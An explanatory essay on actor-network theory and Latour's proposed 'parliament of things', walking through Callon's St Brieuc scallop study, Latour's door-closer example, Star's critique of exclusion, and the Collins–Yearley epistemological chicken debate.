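# Actor-Network Theory and the Parliament of Things: How Non-Human Entities Could Be Represented in Collective Decisions

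## What actor-network theory says and what the parliament of things proposes

Actor-network theory is a way of studying society that describes people and things in the same terms, by the effects they have on each other. The sociologists Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and John Law developed it in the early 1980s with colleagues at the Centre de Sociologie de l'Innovation, part of the École des mines in Paris. Latour later based a political proposal on it, the "parliament of things", in which people who speak for rivers, microbes or chemicals sit with people who speak for voters, companies and governments.

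Actor-network theory grew out of the sociology of science. In *Outline of a Parliament of Things*, first published in 1994, Latour (2018) describes two older schools. One studied scientists' training, careers, institutions and publications, but not the things they researched, such as soil. The other studied scientific ideas, such as plate tectonics, but not the scientists who developed them. Neither paid much attention to what researchers do at work. Callon, Latour and others therefore followed research projects wherever they led. Callon's study of the fuel cell ran from the ions at the tip of an electrode to the carmaker Renault and French energy policy.

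Sociologists in Edinburgh had already argued that questions about knowledge are also questions about social order, and they looked to society to explain what scientists accept as true. Callon and Latour thought society was the wrong place to look for the explanation. In *Reassembling the Social*, an introduction to the theory, Latour rejects the idea that "the social" is a special material lying behind law, science or religion. On this view, society results from the ties that legal precedents, machines, viruses and speeches create between people, and the sociologist's job is to trace those ties.

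### The basic terms

An actor is anything, human or not, that makes a difference to what others do. Latour's examples include the gate number on a boarding pass, which sends a traveller to one end of an airport, and the SARS virus, which prevented people in quarantine from meeting their parents and partners. Since "actor" suggests a person with intentions, writers in this tradition often prefer "actant", a word from the linguist Algirdas Julien Greimas's theory of stories. An actant is whatever fills a role in the action. For example, an alarm clock and a flatmate who bangs on the door can both fill the role of waking somebody up.

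A network is the set of associations that give an actor its abilities, and it need not include cables or pipes. In *We Have Never Been Modern*, Latour (1993) traced connections from the button on an aerosol can to the Antarctic sky, a university in California, the mountains around Lyon, the chemistry of inert gases and perhaps the United Nations. Whether the can is a harmless household product or a danger to the planet depends on which of these connections exist.

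The hole in the ozone layer is a hybrid, an entity that belongs to both nature and society. It consists of chemical reactions in the upper atmosphere but also depends on refrigerators, company boards and international treaties. Latour found hybrids on nearly every page of a daily newspaper, such as frozen embryos, whales wearing radio collars, and a slag heap in northern France that had become an ecological preserve because rare plants grew on it. He also calls them "quasi-objects".

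Callon added a rule of method, generalised symmetry, under which the analyst describes the natural and social sides of a dispute in one vocabulary. Suppose a letter never arrives, either because a postal worker held it back or because rain washed out the address. An analyst who follows the rule writes in both cases that something interrupted the delivery, instead of using the language of motives for the worker and of causes for the rain. The rule applies only to descriptions, so it does not imply that rain has intentions or that rain and postal workers deserve the same treatment.

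Networks grow by translation, in which one actor defines the roles of others, enlists them and comes to speak for them. Callon set out its stages in a 1986 study of scallops and fishermen in the bay of Saint-Brieuc.

The central claim behind all these terms is that an object is what trials show it does to other things. A trial is any test in which the object could have behaved differently. In Louis Pasteur's trials, microbes made unsterilised liquids ferment, while sterilised liquids stayed unchanged. If the results had been different, Pasteur would have had to describe something else. An object's properties are therefore the results of its trials so far, and a new trial can add to them or overturn them.

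Many scientists took this as a denial that the world exists. In *Pandora's Hope*, Latour (1999) recalls a psychologist at a meeting in Brazil who took him aside and asked, seriously, whether he believed in reality. Latour laughed and said of course he did. In his view, the study of laboratories had added reality to science because it showed how much equipment, skill and argument go into a sound fact. A fact can be the product of human work and still be true. Latour's account of modern politics centers on a harder question, which is who has the authority to report what an object did in a trial.

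### Boyle, Hobbes and the modern constitution

Latour uses the term "modern constitution" for the unwritten division in which science represents things and politics represents people. He reconstructs it from a quarrel in seventeenth-century England between the natural philosopher Robert Boyle and the political philosopher Thomas Hobbes, and he takes the history from Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer's *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985).

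Boyle had a pump that drew the air out of a glass vessel. In the experiment he cared about most, the vessel held a tube of mercury standing upside down in a basin of mercury. As a technician worked the pump, the air pressure on the basin fell, and the mercury in the tube dropped nearly to the level of the basin. The pump was expensive and it leaked. Boyle gathered trustworthy gentlemen who could attest that the mercury had dropped, whatever the cause, rather than trying to prove from first principles what had happened. He defended this practice by pointing to the English courts, which required two witnesses for a treason conviction.

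Boyle went further and treated objects as a kind of witness. In a discussion of water pressure, he argued that its effects on inanimate bodies should count for more than the reports of ignorant divers, because such bodies are "not capable of prepossessions", or prejudices. Latour sees this as a new arrangement, in which a mute thing's behaviour leaves a mark on an instrument and a scientist reports what the mark means.

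Hobbes objected that Boyle and a group of gentlemen claimed the right to establish facts with an air pump in a private room, outside the state's control, and then to invoke those facts against everyone else. He had lived through civil war and believed it would continue as long as people could appeal to an authority above the sovereign, whether God, spirits or Nature. In his theory, citizens agree by contract to let one sovereign speak for them all, and nothing stands above the sovereign. Hobbes also denied that a vacuum was possible and held that an invisible ether filled the pump. Boyle put a feather in the vessel to detect the ether's wind, and the feather did not move, but Hobbes would not accept that such an experiment could settle so large a question.

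Latour reads the two opponents as writing a single settlement. The sovereign speaks for citizens, who cannot all speak at once, and the scientist speaks for objects, which cannot speak at all. Either may represent them faithfully or betray them. This likeness was hidden because the settlement assigned the two kinds of representation to separate institutions. Scientists in laboratories would speak for things and stay out of politics, while the state would speak for people and leave things to the scientists.

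Shapin and Schaffer drew a different conclusion, ending their book by saying that knowledge, like the state, is a product of human actions, and that Hobbes was right. Latour answers that Hobbes was wrong. He objects that the two historians investigated where the "spring of the air" came from but used words such as "power" and "interest" as if these had no history, although Hobbes had helped to invent their modern meaning. Generalised symmetry rules out explaining the pump by English society, because that takes one half of the settlement for granted.

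The modern constitution, as Latour sets it out, gives four guarantees, and he proposes a replacement for each.

| | Modern constitution | Latour's replacement |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nature is not of human making, although scientists construct facts in laboratories | The production of nature and the production of society are inseparable |
| Second | People alone make their society, although they need more and more objects to hold it together | Nature is still objective and society still free, but both are results of the same visible work |
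| Third | Nature and society remain completely distinct | Freedom is the capacity to sort and recombine hybrids, with no single line of progress to dictate the choice |
| Fourth | God is absent from both but available as an arbiter | An enlarged democracy regulates the production of hybrids and can slow it down |

The third guarantee explains why hybrids multiply. Modern societies sort the world into pure nature and pure society, which Latour calls "purification", while mixing the two in laboratories and factories. Because they officially recognize only the pure categories, no institution is responsible for asking whether a particular mixture should exist. A chemist can speak for chlorofluorocarbons (the gases in old refrigerators and spray cans) as molecules, and a member of parliament can speak for the people who buy refrigerators. Neither represents the ozone hole, which combines the gases,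 the industry, people's habits and the atmosphere. Latour contrasts modern societies with those that think about such mixtures all the time and, he suggests, therefore keep them from spreading. By 1994 he was describing the ecological crisis as the point at which hybrids had become too numerous for the old categories to absorb.

This is a large conclusion to rest on one quarrel, as Latour concedes. He describes the constitution as a speculative exercise, admits that he lacks the historians' skills and presents his main hypotheses as too crude. The likeness between the scientist and the sovereign as spokespersons holds up well, because it depends only on what each of them does. The claim that purification caused hybrids to multiply is much less secure. Supporting it would require comparing societies that separate nature from politics with societies that do not, and the book only sketches that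 comparison. The case for the parliament depends mainly on the likeness between scientists and politicians. If both speak for others and can get it wrong, there is a reason to question them together, whether or not purification caused hybrids to multiply.

### The proposal from 1991 to 2005

The parliament of things first appears in the closing pages of *We Have Never Been Modern*, published in French in 1991 and in English in 1993. Latour imagines a meeting about the ozone hole. One representative speaks for the hole, another for the chemical company Monsanto, a third for the company's workers, and others for the voters of New Hampshire, polar weather and the state. Latour says no revolution is needed, since scientists, officials and industrialists already negotiate such matters and need only do so openly. He gives no rules of procedure and leaves it to others to convene the assembly.

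In the 1994 outline, Latour proposes a single forum to replace the old system, which had a parliament for values, scientific bodies for facts and a layer of administrators between them. Scientists bring in non-human constituents and define what these can do and how far they resist. Administrators speak for their departments, record what everyone has agreed and organise tests when members dispute a representative's reliability. The forum works more like a laboratory than a chamber of deputies, because it runs an experiment and has to learn from the results.

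Latour's example is the Amazon. In the 1950s a soil scientist got good results on certain plots and concluded that poor forest land throughout the basin could become lasting pasture. The plots turned out to be unusually favourable, and developers never found such soil again. By then the generalisation had become tied to the Brazilian military's plans and to government subsidies. Other soil scientists blamed bulldozers and cattle for compacting the ground. In Latour's forum these rival scientists would sit with rubber tappers, employers, ecologists and an international bank. He considers losing a vote there very different from having no seat, because a minority can find allies and become a majority later, while those outside the room have no way to correct a mistake. He also wants trials to start small, so that a wrong guess about soil does not destroy a forest. He insists that this is not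 a utopia, because the negotiations already take place, but in secret and without anyone keeping track of the failures.

*Politics of Nature*, published in French in 1999 and in English in 2004, turns the outline into a full constitutional procedure. Latour argues that modern thought already has two houses, nature and society, and he replaces them with two new ones that divide the work differently. He calls the humans and non-humans who come together in this way the "collective". *Power, but not just to people*, a review in Times Higher Education, found some of the book's symmetries true to life but complained that there were "no really convincing case studies". That is a serious weakness in a book that claims to describe what people already do.

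The last of the four texts, *From Realpolitik to Dingpolitik* (Latour, 2005), introduces the catalogue of *Making Things Public*, an exhibition that Latour and the curator Peter Weibel held at the ZKM, an art centre in Karlsruhe. The essay's title plays on *Realpolitik*, the politics of hard interests, and *Ding*, German for "thing". In the old Germanic languages, the word for a thing also meant an assembly. Norwegian *ting* still has both senses, and Iceland's parliament is called the Althing. Latour uses the double meaning to argue that people gather in politics because some matter divides them, and that the matter comes before their opinions. The essay also extends the proposal beyond parliaments, since the exhibition considered laboratories, supermarkets and churches as places where people assemble around things.

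### Who sits in the parliament

In the parliament of things, human spokespersons do the voting and bargaining. Every speaker in Latour's ozone meeting is a person. Natures are present, he writes, "but with their representatives, scientists who speak in their name". The phrase "parliament of things" can mislead readers into thinking that rivers and microbes hold seats and cast votes. Latour encourages such readings when he writes of a democracy extended to things themselves, and Lash (1999) begins *Objects that Judge* by saying that Latour "argues for the rights of the object".

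The parliament of things changes the expert's position. In the old arrangement, a meteorologist told politicians the facts from outside the chamber, and a politician who doubted them seemed to be doubting nature. In Latour's forum, the meteorologist is one representative among several. The member for the chemical workers can ask how the measurements were made, what evidence would count against them and whether the polar air might behave differently. The meteorologist can likewise ask how many workers the member consulted, and when.

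## How to trace which things take part in a dispute

Before anyone can speak for a thing in an assembly, somebody has to notice that it matters. Officials who organise a public inquiry usually start from a list of interested parties, such as companies, residents and agencies, but the list leaves out whatever nobody has thought of yet. Actor-network theory offers two methods for finding what the list misses. Callon follows one participant through a dispute and writes down everyone and everything that participant has to win over. Latour picks one object, imagines it gone and works out what people would have to do in its place.

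### Callon's three rules

In *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, Callon (1986) set out three rules to keep investigators from explaining the outcome of a scientific dispute by classes, professions or interests. He ruled out these explanations because he thought sociologists disagree about society at least as much as scientists disagree about nature.

The first rule is agnosticism, which means that the investigator takes no side in the scientific argument and does not correct what the participants say about society. If they are still arguing over what somebody wants, the investigator leaves the question open. For example, the French electricity company EDF announced that the use of electric vehicles would inevitably grow by the end of the twentieth century. Callon asks who could have told an investigator at that moment what Renault really wanted.

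The second rule, generalised symmetry, is to describe natural and social matters in the same vocabulary. Callon admits that many vocabularies would work and that his own is no more valid than the others. His can sound odd, since researchers "negotiate" with larvae just as they do with colleagues. By this he means only that the larvae may or may not do what the researchers expect.

Under the third rule, free association, the investigator drops any prior division between natural and social events and records the links that the participants themselves make. This makes the list of participants longer. Few people listing the parties to a fisheries dispute would start with larvae a quarter of a millimetre long, but in St Brieuc Bay much depended on how those larvae attached themselves to things.

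### The scallops of St Brieuc Bay

The study concerns the scallop *Pecten maximus*, which French boats fished off Normandy, in the roadstead of Brest and in St Brieuc Bay, on the north coast of Brittany. By the early 1970s, years of starfish, hard winters and year-round dredging had nearly wiped out the Brest stock. The St Brieuc stock held up better. Its scallops lose their coral, or roe, in spring and summer, and because customers preferred scallops with coral, the boats stayed in port for half the year. Catches there were still falling, however. In 1972 scientists and fishermen's representatives met in Brest to discuss whether cultivating scallops could increase the supply.

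Researchers from CNEXO, a public body for ocean research, had brought a technique back from Japan. Growers there hung fine-mesh bags in the sea. Larvae drifted in, attached themselves by a thread to the material inside, and soon grew too big to get out. The growers later sowed the young scallops on the seabed. Production in Mutsu Bay rose from 430 tonnes in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1972, according to *Résultats préliminaires de l'expérience de collecte de naissain de coquille Saint-Jacques*, a conference paper by Buestel, Dao and Muller-Feuga that Callon quotes often. But the Japanese scallop is a different species, and French fishermen had never seen a young *Pecten maximus* attached to anything.

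Callon follows three of the researchers through four stages, which he calls the moments of translation. He warns that they overlap in practice.

In the first moment, problematisation, one participant defines a problem so that everyone else appears to need its solution. In their reports, the researchers described the other parties, their goals, and the obstacles each faced.

| Actor | Aim the researchers assigned to it | Obstacle |
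|---|---|---|
| Scallops | To survive and multiply | Predators |
| Fishermen | To protect their long-term income | Their pursuit of short-term profit |
| Scientific colleagues | To learn about the species | No observations of young scallops in the sea |
| The three researchers | To advance knowledge and restock the bay | Not knowing whether the larvae anchor |

Every route in the table depends on whether *Pecten maximus* anchors itself when young. Callon calls this question an obligatory passage point, because nobody can reach their aim without going through it. The researchers made themselves indispensable by offering to answer it. Somebody convening an assembly could use the table as a first draft of the membership. But the researchers wrote all of it, and neither the fishermen nor the scallops had yet done anything to confirm the researchers' assumptions about them.

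In the second moment, interessement, one actor tries to hold the others to the roles it has given them. Callon derives the word from the Latin *inter-esse*, to be in between. An actor interests another by getting between it and whatever might give it a different role. The bags did this physically, protecting the larvae from starfish that would eat them, currents that could carry them off and dredges that could crush them. To interest the fishermen's delegates and the scientific colleagues, the researchers used meetings, graphs of the falling stock and accounts of the Japanese success.

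Enrolment, the third moment, occurs only if the others accept their roles. In the summer of 1973 the researchers laid six towlines (anchored lines carrying rows of bags) in St Brieuc Bay, and four worked well at first. Larvae settled best in the inner bay, where tidal currents were weakest, and within about five metres of the seabed. Young scallops grew more slowly in bags filled with straw, broom or horsehair, because these materials packed down and blocked the water. Callon presents each adjustment as a concession the researchers made to the larvae. Buestel and colleagues were more cautious about the inner bay. They had picked sites that one boat could visit in a day, and they said the comparison needed repeating.

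By that autumn the researchers had collected more than 500 young scallops in the bay, or about 40 in a well-placed bag. The Japanese had obtained 200 per bag in their first year, while at Brest most bags contained none. The researchers therefore had to settle with their colleagues whether 40 was enough to show that the species anchors. The colleagues agreed that the result was no accident but wanted credit for earlier biologists, who had already described the anchoring. The fishermen's delegates accepted the plan without discussion.

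The fourth moment, mobilisation, concerns who speaks for whom. The researchers had dealt with only a few hundred larvae, a few delegates and the colleagues who came to conferences, but they drew conclusions about all the scallops in the bay, all the fishermen and the whole scientific community. Callon compares counting the larvae to an election. Each attached larva is a ballot, and the colleagues who watched the researchers open the bags in Brest were like scrutineers at the opening of a ballot box. The researchers called the sorting *dépouillement*, which is also the French word for counting votes. They then turned the totals into tables and curves, which let them state in a lecture hall what the scallops of St Brieuc do.

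The comparison between fishermen and larvae works better as an account of sampling than of voting. A fisherman who votes chooses between candidates, while a larva sinks until it meets an obstacle. But in both cases a small group stands for a larger one, which may turn out to behave differently. The printed discussion from the conference shows the two kinds of spokesperson working together. When a colleague asked whether the Brest stock was holding up, Dao said he would prefer a fishermen's representative to answer. A man named Didou replied that it was. Dao then added that it was holding at a very low level, since the catch had dropped from 3,000 tonnes a year in the early 1950s to 200 from 1963.

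### How the alliance came apart

In the years that followed, the researchers put out their bags again and, in Callon's account, found them empty. They blamed water temperature, unexpected currents, predators and disease. They had moved the young scallops from the first collection to a part of the seabed protected by a concrete belt, but one Christmas Eve a crowd of fishermen dredged it. The fishermen abandoned the long-term plan their delegates had backed without a word of explanation. Scientific colleagues, the laboratory's director and the organisations funding the work began to have doubts. Callon describes both setbacks as failures of representation, since neither the larvae in the first bags nor the fishermen's delegates had represented the rest of their group. His account ends with the researchers changing their equipment and starting a campaign to persuade the fishermen.

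Callon calls the first anchorages the only ones, but the biologists' later publications report larger catches in some later years. In *Collecte de naissain de pectinidés en Bretagne*, Buestel, Dao and Lemarié (1979) report that redesigned bags caught up to 370 young scallops each in 1975, against 30 to 50 in the best bags of 1973. The team had given up the floating Japanese rig because of the Breton tides and waves, and a finer mesh doubled the catch. In 1976 they gathered 150,000 young scallops in the bay, according to a later review by Dao, Buestel and colleagues, *Le programme de repeuplement de coquille Saint-Jacques*. After that the yield became erratic, with one to five scallops per bag in 1980 and five to 100 in 1981. Buestel and Dao (1979) had already concluded that collection was not reliable enough, because it depended on the breeding stock and the climate.

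The fishermen's record is also more mixed than the Christmas Eve raid suggests. In 1978, on the biologists' advice, the authorities closed 3,500 hectares to fishing for a year. The fishermen respected the closure, although this required heavy surveillance, and it had the effect the biologists wanted.

Callon was right that the larvae and the fishermen could depart from what their spokespersons promised, but he made this departure look more clear-cut than it was. Some of the early failures may have been due more to the equipment than to the larvae. The case also shows how much the findings of a trace depend on when it ends. In 1973 or 1976, an investigator would have listed the larvae as dependable partners in the project, but in 1980 as its main problem.

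### Latour's test: imagine the object gone

Callon's method only works on a dispute that is already under way, in which somebody is recruiting allies. But many objects affect what people do without anyone discussing them. Latour's *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (1992) proposes a test for such objects, with a door as the first example.

One freezing February day, a handwritten notice on the door of the Halle aux Cuirs, a building in Paris where historians of science worked, read, "The Groom Is On Strike, For God's Sake, Keep The Door Closed". "Groom" is a French trade name for an automatic door-closer. To find out what such a device does, Latour recommends listing in one column what people do with it in place, and in a second column the work that people or other things would have to do without it. The difference between the columns gives the size of the device's role.

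Latour starts with the door's hinges, which let a visitor enter the building with a gentle push instead of breaking through the wall and then rebuilding it. He calls the transfer of work between people and things, in either direction, delegation. He then goes through several ways of getting the door closed again, each of which requires something of someone.

| Device | Work it takes over | What it demands in return |
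|---|---|---|
| Hinges | Breaking and rebuilding the wall | Visitors must remember to close the door |
| Human porter | Closing the door after each visitor | Wages and constant supervision |
| Strong spring | The porter's job | Visitors must pass through quickly or the door hits them |
| Spring with hydraulic piston | The porter's job, without the slamming | Visitors must be strong enough to push the door open |

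Latour calls the demands in the last column "prescription", a term he takes from his colleague Madeleine Akrich. These demands are easy to overlook because people who can meet them do so without thinking. The two-column test therefore identifies the object, the people it was designed for, and the people it was not designed for.

The test also works on the scallops, because the Breton biologists eventually had to do what the second column describes. When wild larvae proved unreliable and imports of young scallops from Ireland and Scotland fell away, the team turned to a hatchery in Brest, where staff had to get adult scallops to spawn, raise the larvae in tanks, filter seawater for the nursery, grow the young in cages at sea and then sow them on the bottom. In 1984 the hatchery produced 23 million larvae and ended up with 800,000 young scallops, and Dao and colleagues write that the work gradually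 occupied most of the national programme's staff. Decades later, Tissot (2013), in *Modélisation des activités de pêche à la drague en rade de Brest*, describes a fleet of about 60 boats that landed some 400 tonnes of scallops a year from grounds that people still kept stocked by seeding.

Usually nobody has removed the object to see what happens, so the answer depends on what the investigator imagines. If the hinges vanished, most people would hang a curtain in the gap rather than take a sledgehammer to the wall, which makes the hinges look much less important. Latour acknowledges that the method has dangers and prefers written evidence where it exists. He suggests looking in instruction manuals, training sessions, designers' early plans and accident records. After the space shuttle exploded, he notes, investigators produced thousands of pages on parts that had until then worked unnoticed.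 An investigator who has to imagine the object gone should compare it with the cheapest substitute people would actually use.

Latour also suggests asking what each part of a device is there to prevent. He uses "programme of action" for the behaviour designers want and "antiprogramme" for the behaviour they are guarding against. His example is a key once common in Berlin apartment buildings. A tenant who has unlocked the front door cannot pull the key back out. To recover it, the tenant has to push it through to the other side and turn it again, which relocks the door. To understand the key's odd shape, one has to know that tenants kept leaving the door unlocked.

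In a dispute, asking this question reveals opponents that nobody has mentioned. For example, the St Brieuc towlines had chains above their anchors. Buestel and colleagues explain that the chains kept the tide from changing the tension on the lines, since it rises and falls by four to seven metres in Brittany, compared with one metre in Japan. An investigator who asked about the chains would have added the tide to the list.

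### The tracing in steps

Neither author wrote a manual, but an investigator can combine the two methods in the following order.

1. Choose one participant who is trying to change something, and collect what that person or group has written and said about it. Callon worked from the articles, reports and minutes on the St Brieuc experiments and about twenty interviews.
2. List every person and thing that the participant mentions. Keep them in one list, and write beside each what the participant expects it to do.
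3. Find the question that all these expectations depend on. At St Brieuc it was whether the larvae anchor.
4. For each entry, find the device or argument meant to hold it to its role. Ask what that device keeps out, and add the answer to the list.
5. Write down who speaks for each entry, how many individuals that person has actually dealt with, and how many the claim covers.
6. Imagine each entry gone, and fill in the two columns. If nobody involved would have to do anything differently, cross it off.
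7. Look for occasions when an entry did not behave as expected, and add whatever people blamed for it.

After the last step, the investigator often has to return to the second. In St Brieuc Bay, for instance, the researchers' excuses for the empty bags included water temperature and disease, so the investigator would add both to the list of actors.

Deciding when to stop is harder, because the connections in any network can be followed without end. Callon says a controversy closes when people consider the spokespersons beyond question. That is a poor guide by itself. Nobody at St Brieuc questioned the fishermen's delegates, but only because the fishermen had not yet acted. It is safer to also require that several new documents or interviews in a row have added nothing that survives the sixth step, and that each important entry on the list has had at least one real chance to behave differently.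 For larvae, that means more than one breeding season. If a deadline forces an assembly to meet sooner, it should treat the list as unfinished.

The steps also work only if an investigator can know what a larva or a door-closer did. The sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley criticized both studies for assuming this.

### Who drops out of the trace

In a chapter of Law's collection *A Sociology of Monsters* (1991), Susan Leigh Star, a sociologist who drew on feminist theory, accepts the method but questions where it starts. In her view, Callon and Latour tell their stories from an executive's position. Latour's Pasteur presents himself differently to farmers, statisticians and public health officials, and he gets the credit for what the whole network achieves. This kind of account leaves out the secretaries, wives and technicians who did much of the work. Star writes that sociologists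 know how to describe translation from the scientist's side, but know much less about the technician's side and less still about the janitor's.

Star's own example is her allergy to onions. She once stopped at a McDonald's on the way to a meeting, asked for a hamburger without onions and waited 45 minutes while the staff served everyone around her immediately. The same thing happened on a second visit. After that she ordered what everyone else ordered, took an extra plastic knife and scraped the onions off. From the company's side, the network now worked perfectly, because a customer was doing a small job that nobody included in their account of how McDonald's operates. Star concludes that a stable network is stable only for some people, and that others often bear the burden of keeping it stable. She would rather begin by asking who benefits, and by looking at people whom the network fails,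 such as a wheelchair user in front of a heavy door.

Callon's text supports her. He says he included only actors whom the three researchers had explicitly invoked. He presents this as a strength because it keeps him from imposing his own categories, but it also leaves out anyone the researchers overlooked.

In the English version of Callon's study, one group of people seems to have been mistranslated as parasites. The study quotes the researchers as saying that much of the variation in their results came from "parasites", and Callon counts these among the enemy forces in the bay. The French paper has *levées "parasites"*. Buestel and colleagues use *levée* throughout for hauling up a line, so the phrase most naturally means stray or unauthorised hauls. They add that many visitors shifted lines and tangled bags, and that the young scallops let go when anyone lifted them out of the water.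 The paper does not identify these visitors, but they were almost certainly people in boats. If they were fishermen, some of the fishermen were interfering with the experiment in its first summer, well before the Christmas Eve raid and during the period when Callon describes them as amused spectators. An investigator who had started from the harbour would probably have asked who the visitors were.

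Starting there would also have raised the question of who was kept out of the fishery. From 1973 a licence limited the size of boats in the St Brieuc fishery and the number of newcomers. Callon mentions in a note that by 1984 its fishermen were earning about £25,000 a year after expenses, for five hours' work a week over half the year. He refers briefly to the privileges that made this possible, but the people who could not get a licence do not appear in his account.

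According to Star, Latour replies that describing people and things in the same terms is a device for seeing how they work together, and doesn't commit anyone to ignoring differences in what people can use or what they go through. His essay on the door partly supports him. Using his own test, Latour finds that the hydraulic closer shuts out his small nephews and his grandmother, and hinders furniture removers and anyone carrying packages, who are mostly working-class or lower-middle-class employees. But a page later his narrator, a technologist, judges that the closer does its job well provided one agrees to ignore such people. Star had already objected to an earlier version of that sentence, and saw no analytic reason to ignore them.

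Later researchers have shown that the method can start elsewhere. *The Routledge Companion to Actor-Network Theory* includes wheelchair activism among its case studies. *A Sociology of Treason* (2014) changes the theory itself by pairing each of Callon's four moments with an opposite, to describe how people become powerless while others build a network. It studies the Athens Metro between 1991 and 1993, when disability organisations tried to influence the first construction works and the Greek government kept them out of the design process. A researcher who followed the metro's builders might have recorded these organisations as a minor obstacle or missed them entirely.

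The reply therefore answers the criticism that actor-network theory cannot reveal exclusion, but not the more practical criticism that investigators tend to miss it. They miss it because they begin with whoever has left the most documents, usually the people building the network. To correct for this, the investigator should carry out the steps at least twice. The second time, the investigator should start from somebody who has to work around the arrangement, and ask what that person does each day to make it function and who benefits. The list will still be incomplete, since every standard fails somebody, and Star does not ask for every exception to be accommodated, such as with a special menu for each allergy. The people found this way may also not get a fair hearing, which depends on how the assembly handles unequal power.

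The remedy also works better for people than for things. A customer can describe scraping off onions, and a fisherman without a licence can describe being turned away, but the larvae that drifted past the bags can't describe what happened to them. To learn about those larvae, the biologists had to collect plankton samples from five depths, which they began doing every week in 1975.

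## Who may say what a thing did: the sociologists' objection

A trace of a dispute contains statements such as "the larvae did not anchor", and somebody has to vouch for them. In the St Brieuc study, Callon relied on the biologists to do this. In *Epistemological chicken*, Collins and Yearley (1992) argued that this dependence defeats the purpose of actor-network theory because it leaves scientists with the last word on what things do.

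"Epistemological Chicken" refers to a game in which children run across a road in front of oncoming cars, and the last to run wins. Collins and Yearley thought sociologists of science had started playing a similar game, in which each new school tried to doubt more than the one before. The first school doubted that nature settles scientific disputes. Steve Woolgar, a British sociologist, applied the same doubt to sociologists' own writings. Callon and Latour then doubted the division between people and things.

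### Why Collins left nature out

In *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (2018), an interview with the sociologist Marcelo Fetz, Collins gives a practical reason for keeping things out of his explanations. (STS stands for science and technology studies.) As a student in the early 1970s, he compared laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. He could easily tell which laboratories had succeeded, because a working laser made its target smoke or burst into flames.

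He then studied physicists looking for gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space. Joe Weber, the pioneer of the field, said his apparatus was detecting them, but others said no apparatus of that kind could. While driving across Nevada, Collins realised that he had no way to tell a working detector from a broken one, and thought he had ruined his doctorate. About twenty minutes later it occurred to him that the physicists couldn't tell either.

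Collins named the problem the experimenter's regress. A good detector is one that gives the right answer about the waves, but the physicists needed a good detector to find out what the right answer was. Repeating the experiment doesn't help, since each side can say that the other's copy doesn't work. Collins therefore studied how the physicists came to agree. At first he thought he was proving that scientific knowledge is socially constructed. In 1981 he decided he could not prove this and kept only a rule of method, "methodological relativism", under which sociologists leave nature out of their explanations. He accepts that nature may determine how disputes turn out, but argues that anyone who looks closely at a dispute will find it hard to see this happening.

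### The argument in steps

Callon and Latour broke this rule when they treated larvae and a door-closer as actors, and Collins and Yearley criticized them for it.

1. Sociologists of science try to explain why scientists believe what they do about nature. They cannot assume that those beliefs are true and then use them in the explanation.
2. Anyone who gives larvae a part in the outcome has to know what the larvae did.
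3. A sociologist can find this out by studying larvae or by relying on people who have studied them.
4. Callon did no marine biology. If he had, he would have been one more biologist in the dispute, and readers could fairly have asked whether he was a good one.
5. He therefore took the biologists' word, just as Latour took for granted what any engineer knows about hinges and pistons.
6. This gives scientists and engineers back the authority that sociologists had spent two decades questioning.
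7. All that remains new is the vocabulary. If "the larvae refused to enter the bags" becomes "few larvae settled in the bags", the result is a story that a conventional historian of science could have written.

The sociologist Andrew Pickering, who edited the book in which the chapter appeared, reduces this to a dilemma in *The Mangle of Practice* (1993). If sociologists treat reports about things as the work of scientists, they should explain those reports in human terms, and the things themselves play no part. If they take the things seriously, they have to defer to the scientists, who own the instruments. Either way, he says, a self-respecting sociologist would seem to have to leave the things alone.

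The fourth step is the hardest to answer. Despite his own rule of agnosticism, Callon reported as fact that the bags came up empty in the later years, which the biologists' publications contradict. He took a side without any way to check whether it was right.

### The reply: a second axis

Latour and Callon (1992) replied in the same book with *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!* The title is a pun on the University of Bath, where Collins worked. They say they are accused of bringing back naturalism, the view that nature settles scientific disputes, and technical determinism, the view that machines shape society.

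Callon and Latour admit that the charge is fair by their critics' measure, which places writers on a line from those who explain scientific results by nature to those who explain them by society. On this line, giving any credit to a scallop moves a writer back towards the scientists. But they reject the line as the only measure and draw a second axis across it, from unstable to stable.

The first anchorages at St Brieuc show what the second axis adds. The first count of young scallops was at the unstable end of this axis, because nobody had yet agreed whether the number reflected the species, the bags, the site or luck. Once the colleagues accepted the count, "*Pecten maximus* anchors" could pass as a fact of nature, and "the fishermen support restocking" could pass as a fact about society. Callon and Latour argue that nature and society are both results of this sorting, so neither can explain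 how it went. They also say that they want to explain society and never wanted to give a social explanation of anything. They think that things are a large part of what holds society together.

The reply is that Collins and Yearley are open to the same objection, because they doubt every statement about larvae but accept groups, interests and agreements without question. They openly recommend that sociologists take the social world for granted in their work, as scientists take the natural world for granted in the laboratory. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*, an essay on the debate, calls Collins a "sociological foundationalist" for this reason.

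Collins does have a defence, which rests on his view that people learn a science as they learn a language, by spending time with those who already speak it. He held himself to that standard when he gave up a study of the theory of amorphous semiconductors after about a dozen interviews because he couldn't understand the science. A sociologist can learn to talk with physicists or fishermen in this way, but nobody can learn to talk with larvae, so there is some reason to trust a sociologist more about people than about scallops. But the advantage is limited. The fishermen's delegates at St Brieuc knew the fishermen far better than any sociologist did, and they still failed to foresee the Christmas Eve raid.

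Callon and Latour also argue that it takes as much work to withhold intention from something as to ascribe it. Students of animal behaviour, for instance, have to run careful experiments to show that an animal is following a simple reflex and has no plan. This is a good answer to their critics' complaint about vocabulary, which assumes that calling a larva an actor is an extravagant step and calling it a mechanism is the safe default. But it doesn't help with access, because biologists would have to run the experiments in either case.

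### Can a sociologist watch things directly?

Pickering wants to give things a role in the account, and he agrees with Callon and Latour that there are more than two options, but he is less happy with the one they chose. As he understands it, though he admits he isn't sure he does, they fall back on semiotics, the study of signs and texts. In a text, an actor can start as a rumour, become a real substance and then turn out to be an error, and an analyst can follow these changes without deciding what exists.

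Pickering calls this ingenious but also a kind of retreat. Actor-network theory was supposed to show science as work with machines and substances that do things, but semiotics leads back to what scientists write about them. In a footnote, he gives the example of Latour's reply to the historian Simon Schaffer, who had accused Latour of crediting non-humans with agency they do not have. Latour responded with a close reading of a single memoir by Pasteur.

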